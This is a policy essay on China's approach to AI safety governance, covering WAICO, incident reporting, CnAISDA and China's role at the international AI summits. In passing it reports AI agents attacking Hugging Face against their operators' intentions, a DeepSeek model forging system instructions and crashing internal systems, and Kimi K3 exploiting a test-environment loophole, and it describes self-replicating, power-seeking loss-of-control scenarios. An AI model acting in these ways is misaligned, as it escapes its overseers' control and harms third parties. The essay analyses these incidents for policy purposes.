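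Sceptics point to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. It operates outside the United Nations and had 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By August it had 37 members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes it as the product of years of work on an alternative to the existing rules. When Xi promoted the idea in 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that he wanted the organization to coordinate governance rules and technical standards.

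Setting standards can also help a country's companies sell their products. According to The Star's *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025), China tried to define the global rules for 5G mobile networks partly so that its companies could win customers abroad. An official commentary on version 2.0 of the Governance Framework, which Colville quotes in the later China Media Project article, similarly says the framework will help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare Chinese AI to expand globally. The government's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the technology's benefits, ahead of national security and economic growth.

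Helping poorer countries can serve the same purpose. China and Zambia lead a group at the United Nations that is supposed to help members build AI capacity. When Colville and colleagues wrote their report, only Chinese companies had presented products to the group. Political content may spread with the products. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state-centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on an Alibaba model, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government.

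All this is good evidence that China wants influence, as most large countries do. It would be a reason to exclude China only if taking part gave China power it would otherwise lack, and if China used that power to weaken rules on severe risks. Air Street's own examples suggest otherwise. It says many of China's efforts failed because democracies worked together to block them, which they could do only because they were in the same organisations. Excluding China from safety talks wouldn't have stopped it from founding WAICO, and might have made WAICO more attractive to countries that resent exclusion. Bilateral talks with Washington are even harder for China to control, because they involve no votes.

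A desire for status can even encourage safety, because a government that wants foreigners to trust its country's AI would suffer badly if a Chinese model helped someone carry out a major attack. The 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on CnAISDA traces the interest in safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, rather than to a diplomatic project, although it adds that the government still ranked safety below economic growth.

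Air Street's most troubling example concerns compliance rather than influence. Air Street says China still breaks many of the promises it made to open its markets when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. If that record is a fair guide to how China would treat an AI agreement, the important question is whether others would notice a breach.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

In October 2026 Colville asked what would happen if a Chinese company's agents carried out an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He acknowledges that American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. But Hugging Face told the public about the July attack, and OpenAI published its own account later. He argues that disclosure by either the victim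 or the developer is less reliable in China, because serious incidents at both go to the authorities. Z.ai has already withdrawn a public list of software flaws that its model found, and says it will publish future ones through state databases.

Companies have good reason not to test what the authorities will allow. Wang recalls that the authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. In the United States, journalists, lawyers and campaign groups might expose a company that broke its word, but Wang says the Chinese government has crushed most such groups and individuals in China. Air Street adds older examples of official secrecy, including a four-month cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak.

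This is the most serious of the sceptics' arguments because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A developer could sincerely adopt a safety policy, break it by accident and then not be free to say so.

So far, though, Colville has found a weakness in the reporting system but no cover-up. DeepSeek has been fairly candid, reporting that its model tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. He knows of no evidence, from the companies or outside testers, that a Chinese model has broken out of a properly secured test environment. But he warns that technical papers are no substitute for a reliable incident-reporting system.

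The argument counts against an agreement only if the agreement depends on the companies' word. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other little and shared few values, yet under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Both had joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union breached it by secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. The two treaties differed in many ways, but the Soviet government behaved better when the other side could check.

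AI falls somewhere in between. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking the Chinese government. In August, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in an environment with access to selected websites, and Colville reports that the model went straight to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outside tests can therefore show whether a model is dangerous, but only after its release. They can't show what went wrong during training or what an unreleased model can do. On those questions, foreigners are closer to the position of the 1972 convention's members, unless China allows inspections.

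Some agreements need less openness. For the incident channel to work, Beijing would have to tell Washington about an accident, but neither government would have to tell the public. China's reporting rule might help, since it sends information to the government. The Slovene newspaper article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in Delo, argues, however, that companies in both countries fail to give their governments the information the channel would need. In China, several agencies share oversight, and many of the best experts work at institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models.

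Beijing might fail to report an accident simply because it didn't understand what had happened, which complicates the sceptics' case. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Foreigners would find it hard to tell incapacity from bad faith, and either could leave them uninformed in an emergency.

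### What the sceptics expect

Colville ended his later China Media Project article with the forecast "expect China first, not safety first". He added that people should test their assumptions against what China does and "hope to be surprised".

A refusal by China to slow down AI development would be a poor test of its motives. Gao Wen, a scientist who advises the Chinese government on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Trump has also resisted slowing down, and Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow down at the September summit.

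Open weights are a better test of the sceptics' view, because releasing them has served China well but may conflict with safety. According to Delo, Chinese regulators have sent representatives to the laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Colville's view in late 2025 that Xi's promise of more open-source cooperation made a reversal impossible therefore now looks too confident. A rule that only kept the best models from foreigners would fit the sceptics' view, but they would find it much harder to explain a decision to withhold a model from everyone because it had failed a dangerous-capability test.

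If the sceptics are right, WAICO will mostly produce development projects, statements about sovereignty and customers for Chinese companies. It would be unlikely to produce shared tests for severe risks, especially tests that Chinese developers also had to take.

Sceptics would also expect a foreign victim or an outside tester to reveal the first serious accident involving a Chinese AI agent, and Beijing to confirm it late or not at all. The incident channel has not yet provided evidence against this. Its status was still unclear in December, and American and Chinese negotiators apparently held no follow-up meeting on it at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, though Washington may be as responsible for that as Beijing. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting. If China adopted his proposal and published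 the reports, the sceptics' best argument would be much weaker.

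## How Chinese officials, companies and scientists state their own position

Gong Ke and Gao Wen emphasized different points at the same Hong Kong forum, and such differences are common in China. Officials and scientists say people must keep control of AI, but they disagree about how soon the danger will come. Some executives doubt that Chinese companies have encountered this danger yet.

### The official line

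Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, set out the government's position in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, will help other countries, particularly in the global South, to develop the technology, and favours a framework of rules and standards with broad support. These points come from *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese electronics newspaper 中国电子报. A China Daily reporter, also surnamed Li, quotes the minister as offering to help build a "globally interoperable AI governance system", which implies that countries would keep their own rules but make them compatible.

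In both accounts, the minister talked mostly about access to AI and about standards. He mentioned safety as one aim alongside benefit and fairness, and named none of the severe risks.

Other officials have made the case for poorer countries more bluntly. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, said in May that AI "must not become a game only for the rich countries", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good* (2026). At another UN meeting in Geneva in July, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government think tank, said that "open source is good for all countries". Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) describes the implicit offer as open models that can help a poorer country develop, when the best American ones can be expensive and restricted. The argument was timely because the Trump administration had barred foreigners from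 using Fable 5 only weeks earlier.

Xi Jinping gave more attention to danger in his Shanghai speech on 17 July. According to the summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he made four points, the first on innovation and the second on risk. He called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which was probably aimed at American chip restrictions. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years.

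"Human control" may mean more to Chinese officials than keeping AI systems from escaping control. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, points to an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, which suggests that the Party also wants to preserve human judgement and power in a society full of AI. The same contributor thinks Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect worry about models behaving unpredictably. Chinese regulators do share that worry. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), their Governance Framework has included a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power since its first version in September 2024.

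The new talks with Washington are in tension with the UN's leading role. When a reporter asked in September whether China had changed its position, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the bilateral talks deal with accidents and testing and the UN deals with access and general rules, but they would conflict if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits that other countries then had to accept.

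### "Judged through a Western lens"

In February 2026, shortly before a round of Chinese model releases, people in China's AI industry complained about foreign criticism of their safety work. They said Chinese companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way and that outsiders shouldn't judge them from a Western perspective, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They had some reason to feel singled out, since more than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek.

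Appealing to cultural differences is a reasonable defence for some kinds of risk. Countries have different laws on speech, privacy and public morals, and a company has to obey those of the country where it operates. But a computer virus does the same damage in Shanghai as in London, so a company can't use this defence if its model helps to write one.

The best evidence on how China tests AI safety comes from a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China. CAICT, the think tank that Yu heads, belongs to Li Lecheng's ministry and is central to setting China's AI standards. It found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests tend to focus on whether a model complies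 with China's laws, policies and values.

CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for faulty code and for misuse. It rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. In one part of the test, people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts.

At least one former insider disagrees with the industry's defence. Tu Jinhao, who used to do research at DeepSeek, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work, and that most computing power went to training models. This is one person's account, reported second-hand in tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*. Still, it is plausible for companies that have a fraction of their American rivals' chips, because using chips for safety tests leaves fewer for training.

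### Eric Xu on risks that Chinese developers cannot yet feel

In September 2026, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may see a type of risk that Chinese developers can't. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, presents Xu's remarks as Huawei's answer to American calls for a slowdown and mentions an Oxford researcher who agrees with his premise.

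The measured gap supports only part of what Xu said. He may be right about the most serious incidents, because American laboratories have far more computing power and often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so they probably do meet new kinds of misbehaviour first. But Chinese models are only six or seven months behind on general tests, or eight or nine with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased American models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so if the lag holds, Chinese agents should be capable of something similar by about the spring of 2027. Some Chinese developers have already seen milder trouble. Thorbecke notes in The Korea Times that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a test environment, and that DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

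His advice would be doubtful even if he were right about everything else. A company can learn that others have built a dangerous system without building one itself. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI said it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and Chinese developers can read those disclosures. They would learn less from them than from their own experiments, but they could prepare sooner.

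Xu also has a commercial interest in developers going faster, since Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the computing equipment they would need. This interest may not have influenced him much, because he said separately that Huawei couldn't make enough of this equipment to meet existing demand.

### The charge that a slowdown would hold China back

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow the advance of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. The next day the state-backed tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Guo, speaking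 for the foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. CNA reported the China Daily and foreign ministry statements in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Amodei gave his critics some evidence when, in the same essay, he urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories. A slowdown by the leading companies alone would let the others catch up. It would protect the American lead only if something also slowed China, and chip controls could do that.

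The evidence doesn't show that the safety concern is a pretext. A person can sincerely fear a technology and also want his own country to stay ahead in it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what would happen if China didn't slow down too. He would have little reason to worry about that unless he thought his plan would hurt American companies in some way.

According to the summary in Zaobao's *《环球时报》指Anthropic吁放缓AI发展是“冷战剧本”*, Global Times called safety risks and loss of control a problem for all humanity, and argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. Its main complaint was that Americans were setting the terms. A proposal that treated China as a participant would meet that complaint, though Beijing might still refuse to slow down.

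Three days later, Global Times published a broader version of the charge. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts told Qi (2026) that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. They could cite Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who had said that the United States couldn't pause without losing its edge over China. But this version is much harder to test, because if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American policy on the pace of AI could count against it.

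China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned on the day Global Times attacked Amodei's essay that advanced American models could endanger the computer systems on which essential services in China depend, The Straits Times reports. He gave Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, as examples. If he is right, Beijing also has a reason to welcome slower American progress, because a pause in building stronger models of this kind would give China time to repair its defences.

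### Scientists and lawyers who want power to stop AI

Two days before the minister spoke in Geneva, Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, gave a much darker speech at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. He said that "we must never forget our responsibility, which is to control AI", and that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and wiping them out. He had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. The Chinese news site Guancha reported the Beijing speech in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

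Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also led a report by about 40 experts for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The experts proposed a system centred on the UN in which countries would share safety tests, warn one another of dangers and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on weapons of mass destruction. In an emergency, countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models. The official preference for the UN is therefore compatible with strong rules, although a body with that many members would probably be slow to agree on a halt.

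Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a future superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have legal authority to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions meant to stop officials from abusing the power. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. But the power he proposes would come after a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers don't agree on the need for one.

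Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that AI models stripped of their safety training could make it easier for terrorists to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material. Anyone can try to remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so her warning is awkward for officials who promote open models to the world.

These people are prominent but may not be typical. AI Safety in China reported the conference proposals and both scholars' essays. Its publisher, Concordia AI, works on these risks and looks for others who take them seriously. AI Safety in China also noted that the official summaries of the World Internet Conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

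### Why a state think tank ranks loss of control low

CAICT's November 2025 report illustrates a difference in priorities. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the report's four authors came from CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the industry alliance behind the Chinese Safety Commitments. The report is therefore probably a better guide to thinking inside the government than Zeng's speeches.

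The paper ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives high priority to serious, likely risks that already appear in current systems. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots in some industries get medium priority, because they are likely but do limited harm. The paper rates loss of control over artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, as "medium-low". It describes the potential harm as very severe, but the risk as unlikely in the near term and the technology as immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

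This ranking is a sensible way to divide inspectors and money among familiar problems. It works less well for an irreversible disaster, because preparations must be finished before the disaster becomes likely. The ranking also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible fell well short of the system CAICT had in mind, but they acted against their operators' intentions and harmed another company. By CAICT's criteria, a serious risk that has already appeared in existing systems could belong in the top category.

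Monitoring would answer much of this objection if CAICT did it. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. Ding found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. If CAICT has stopped testing for power-seeking, it could miss signs that its "medium-low" risk has become more likely.

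## Why China joined the international AI safety summits

China has sent officials to summits about losing control of AI even though a Chinese government think tank gives that risk a medium-low priority. It attended at least the first three of the four global AI summits held since 2023, and it now hosts a large annual meeting of its own. Observers have suggested five reasons: China worried about severe risks, wanted a say in the rules, sought international standing, feared that other countries would shut it out of AI as they had out of the trade in advanced chips, and wanted markets for Chinese models.

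The evidence best supports the view that the Chinese government joined for international standing and because it feared being excluded. Market interests became a motive later. Many of the scientists who pushed for China to take part did so because they worried about severe risks from AI, and China's leaders also seem to have become more worried about these risks since 2025.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

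On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the first summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative the next day and used it to oppose technological barriers between countries. Beijing had accepted the British invitation by then but seemed to be keeping the option of withdrawing at the last minute, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

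Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Reuters expected the delegation to include the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of attendees, includes the academy and both companies, as well as Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It does not include Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was then China's best-known rival to ChatGPT, or any of the Chinese chatbot start-ups.

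Wu shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and offered to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). He also defended the open release of models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) reported that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this last remark as a reference to the chip restrictions. China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration that day.

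It is less clear whether China took part on the second day, when Britain held a smaller meeting of ministers from "like-minded" countries and left China off the list of participants. Wu didn't appear in the group photograph, and British officials wouldn't say why. The day after the summit, his ministry announced that he had attended the meeting, The Japan Times reported.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

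The second summit, in May 2024, had a session for leaders and another for ministers. The co-hosts, South Korea and Britain, invited China only to the ministers' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories, although Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

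The ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories agreed to work together on thresholds for deciding when an AI system poses a severe risk, for example because it can evade human oversight. It is unclear why China did not sign. It may have disliked the thresholds, or it may not have wanted to endorse the second half of a summit after missing the first.

Tencent is the only Chinese developer on the participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Z.ai, then called Zhipu, is not on the list but signed the companies' Seoul Commitments.

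The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China, represented by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, joined 57 other countries in calling for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. The statement called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which is closer to Chinese diplomats' usual requests than risk thresholds are. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul Commitments on the sidelines.

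By then the summits were moving away from safety, and their titles changed to match. Britain had held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

### The meetings China hosts or prefers

China's most senior leaders have appeared at WAIC in Shanghai instead of at the summits. Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in 2024 and 2025, the first person of his rank to attend, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). In 2025 he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The conference also released an action plan with 13 proposals, including emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety test results between countries.

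These proposals would matter a great deal if they were carried out. But the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and it made no agency responsible for carrying them out. A meeting of ministers from China and more than 30 other countries and international organisations dealt mainly with poorer countries' access to AI.

Xi came in person for the first time in July 2026. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The evening before the opening, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding WAICO, the organisation Li had proposed. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Togo and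 Brunei signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The 2025 action plan had also urged the UN to start its Global Dialogue on AI Governance soon. Li Lecheng addressed the first session in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue gave Beijing the kind of forum it wanted, one where every UN member can take part and no host can exclude China from sessions or group photographs.

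### How CnAISDA came about

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of well-connected Chinese experts set out to create a counterpart. In June 2024 several of them argued for the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. Some people took the Third Plenum's decision on AI safety the following month as a sign that the leadership would approve.

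Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing to become China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". There was no official announcement until months later, when CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris summit.

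CnAISDA's founders avoided choosing one institution over the others and instead joined several that keep their own identities, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry with little background in AI. Singer and his co-authors guess that it provides administrative support or argues for economic development among members more concerned with safety. Tsinghua seems to be the centre of the network, since CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there.

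CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, bring Chinese experts together and advise the government. In 2025 it showed no sign of having power over Chinese developers, and it didn't test their models, although some of its members do. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

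For some months, only CnAISDA's founders said that the government supported it. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's main economic planning agency, confirmed the support at WAIC in July 2025. He was speaking at a session that CnAISDA had organised, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. At the same session, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

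Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions. They draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, but they are inferring a motive, and their best evidence is that CnAISDA was set up to deal with foreigners. A government that took the risks seriously but didn't want to slow its developers or offend the losing institutes might have set up much the same body. Singer and colleagues distinguish the state from the experts, whose concern about severe risks they consider genuine.

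### Scientists' and companies' unofficial meetings

Chinese scientists joined the international discussion before their government did. In May 2023, several signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action on AI safety. Andrew Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the most prominent series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on the subject.

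The fourth of these dialogues took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before WAIC. The participants warned that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and they called for red lines, with compliance that others could verify. The signatories included the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the chatbot developer StepFun. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed to the World Internet Conference report that Zeng Yi helped to lead.

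Some of this discussion reaches senior officials. Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said at WAIC that AI systems that direct their own training could escape human control. His remarks there don't show what he told the Politburo, and the official summaries of Hinton's meetings don't identify which risks came up.

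Unofficial meetings also let people work on ideas that governments aren't ready to discuss. During WAIC 2025, Chinese, British and American institutions held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, more than a year before the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel.

It is uncertain how independent these scientists are. Yao and other scientists published a paper before the Bletchley summit. Drexel told Henshall that the Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the scientists had cleared the paper with officials. If they had, the officials may have shared the scientists' worries, or may only have found it useful for foreigners to hear them.

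### Worry about severe risks

The best evidence that China's worry about AI safety is sincere comes from early 2025, when such worry was becoming unfashionable. France and India had just announced safety institutes without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. In Paris, US vice president JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". CnAISDA's launch document nevertheless called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". People who only wanted to fit in with the other governments there would probably have left that out.

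Experts wrote that document, but the leadership has since taken a similar position. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, believes Xi's 2026 speech in Shanghai contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

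The main evidence against this motive is how little China has done about severe risks at the summits. It signed the general declaration at Bletchley and the appeal for inclusive AI in Paris, but not the Seoul statement on thresholds for severe risks. It also sent a more senior official to Paris than to Bletchley, although the Paris summit focused less on these risks. Drexel adds that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. These diplomats are not neutral, but their complaint is a fair reason not to take China's statements about common dangers at face value.

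The clearest sign that the Chinese government is really worried about AI safety would be a regulation that requires developers to pass dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model and allows an agency to refuse permission.

Drexel also suggested a more cynical reason for talking about safety. If Chinese leaders decided that chip restrictions had made it impossible to keep up, they might push for strict international rules to slow the Americans down. Talks could at least give China more time. Chinese state media reacted with hostility to Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal, which is some evidence against this motive. His call for tighter chip controls may explain some of the hostility, but a government that mainly wanted to slow its rival would probably have shown more interest in the offer.

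### International standing

China sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit, while its president opened the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Part of the reason for the difference in rank is surely that leaders everywhere like to open their own country's conferences, but Chinese officials have also been frank about the prestige involved. Chen Jie, a vice mayor of Shanghai, called WAIC 2026 "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). A commentary on the Henan provincial government's website, *World AI Conference sends new signals on China's AI development* (2026), claims China is turning "from a follower into a source of reference for the world".

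A wish for standing also explains details that concern about risk does not, such as CnAISDA's English-only website and the science ministry's insistence that Wu had been at a meeting where nobody photographed him. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that, as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing must engage with the concerns other countries share to claim global leadership credibly. Safety is one of those concerns, and more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had called for AI red lines the year before.

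China did not sign the Seoul statement, which suggests that looking responsible was not its only aim. Signing would have had few drawbacks for China, and its absence was conspicuous because 27 other countries had signed.

If China joined the summits mainly for international standing, its effort should depend on how much attention the work gets. Beijing would send ministers to ceremonies and neglect the low-profile technical work that follows, such as comparing test methods with other countries' institutes. Whether CnAISDA does this technical work is one way to check. It has potential partners, since Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy on trying to make models misbehave, a kind of work that rarely makes the news. American partners would be harder to find, partly because the Beijing Academy is on a US trade blacklist.

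### Fear of exclusion

The chip restrictions come up in almost everything China has said at these meetings. Xi launched his governance initiative a day after the 2023 chip rules came out, and Wu alluded to the restrictions at Bletchley. In 2026, Xi again objected to "overstretching" national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). According to the World Internet Conference report, export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

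China had good reason to expect more exclusion. The United States was already coordinating AI policy with its allies through the G7 group of rich democracies, which published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before Bletchley. China was then excluded from some sessions at the summits themselves. Singer and his co-authors call CnAISDA "a passport to important conversations", and such access is most valuable to a country that expects to be excluded.

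Attending the summits has not helped China get more chips, which weakens this explanation, and Washington has tightened its controls since. If chips had been its goal, Beijing could have made its attendance conditional on them or stayed away from Bletchley in protest. China more likely attended to guard against a further loss, in which the United States and its allies would write the rules for advanced AI and then use them to restrict China.

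If Washington relaxed its chip controls, China's response could show whether it joined the summits mainly because it feared exclusion or because it feared AI itself. In the first case it would lose interest in safety meetings, but in the second it would have more reason to attend them, because better chips would bring Chinese developers closer to dangerous systems.

### A say in the rules

The summits made no binding rules, so a government that wanted to shape rules would put more effort into the bodies that write technical standards, as China does. The 2025 action plan urged three international standards organisations, including the ITU, to work faster on AI. In 2026, Xi called on countries to align their governance rules and technical standards, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

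Of the five motives, though, this one best fits China's behaviour in Seoul. A country that cares about rules would read the text closely and refuse to sign one it had little part in writing. But Seoul is only one case, and it is weak evidence without knowing Beijing's reasons.

WAICO gives China a better chance to write rules, but so far mostly for countries that don't make frontier models. The United States has not joined. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology haven't been especially successful. She thinks WAICO is more attractive, partly because developing countries are wary of institutions they didn't help build.

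If China joined the summits to gain a say in the rules, its delegates would circulate drafts, argue over definitions and accept a less prominent seat in exchange for their preferred wording. They would also want the rules to bind others. This motive is compatible with worry about severe risks, because a government that feared foreign AI agents would want some control over how foreigners build them.

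### Markets for Chinese models

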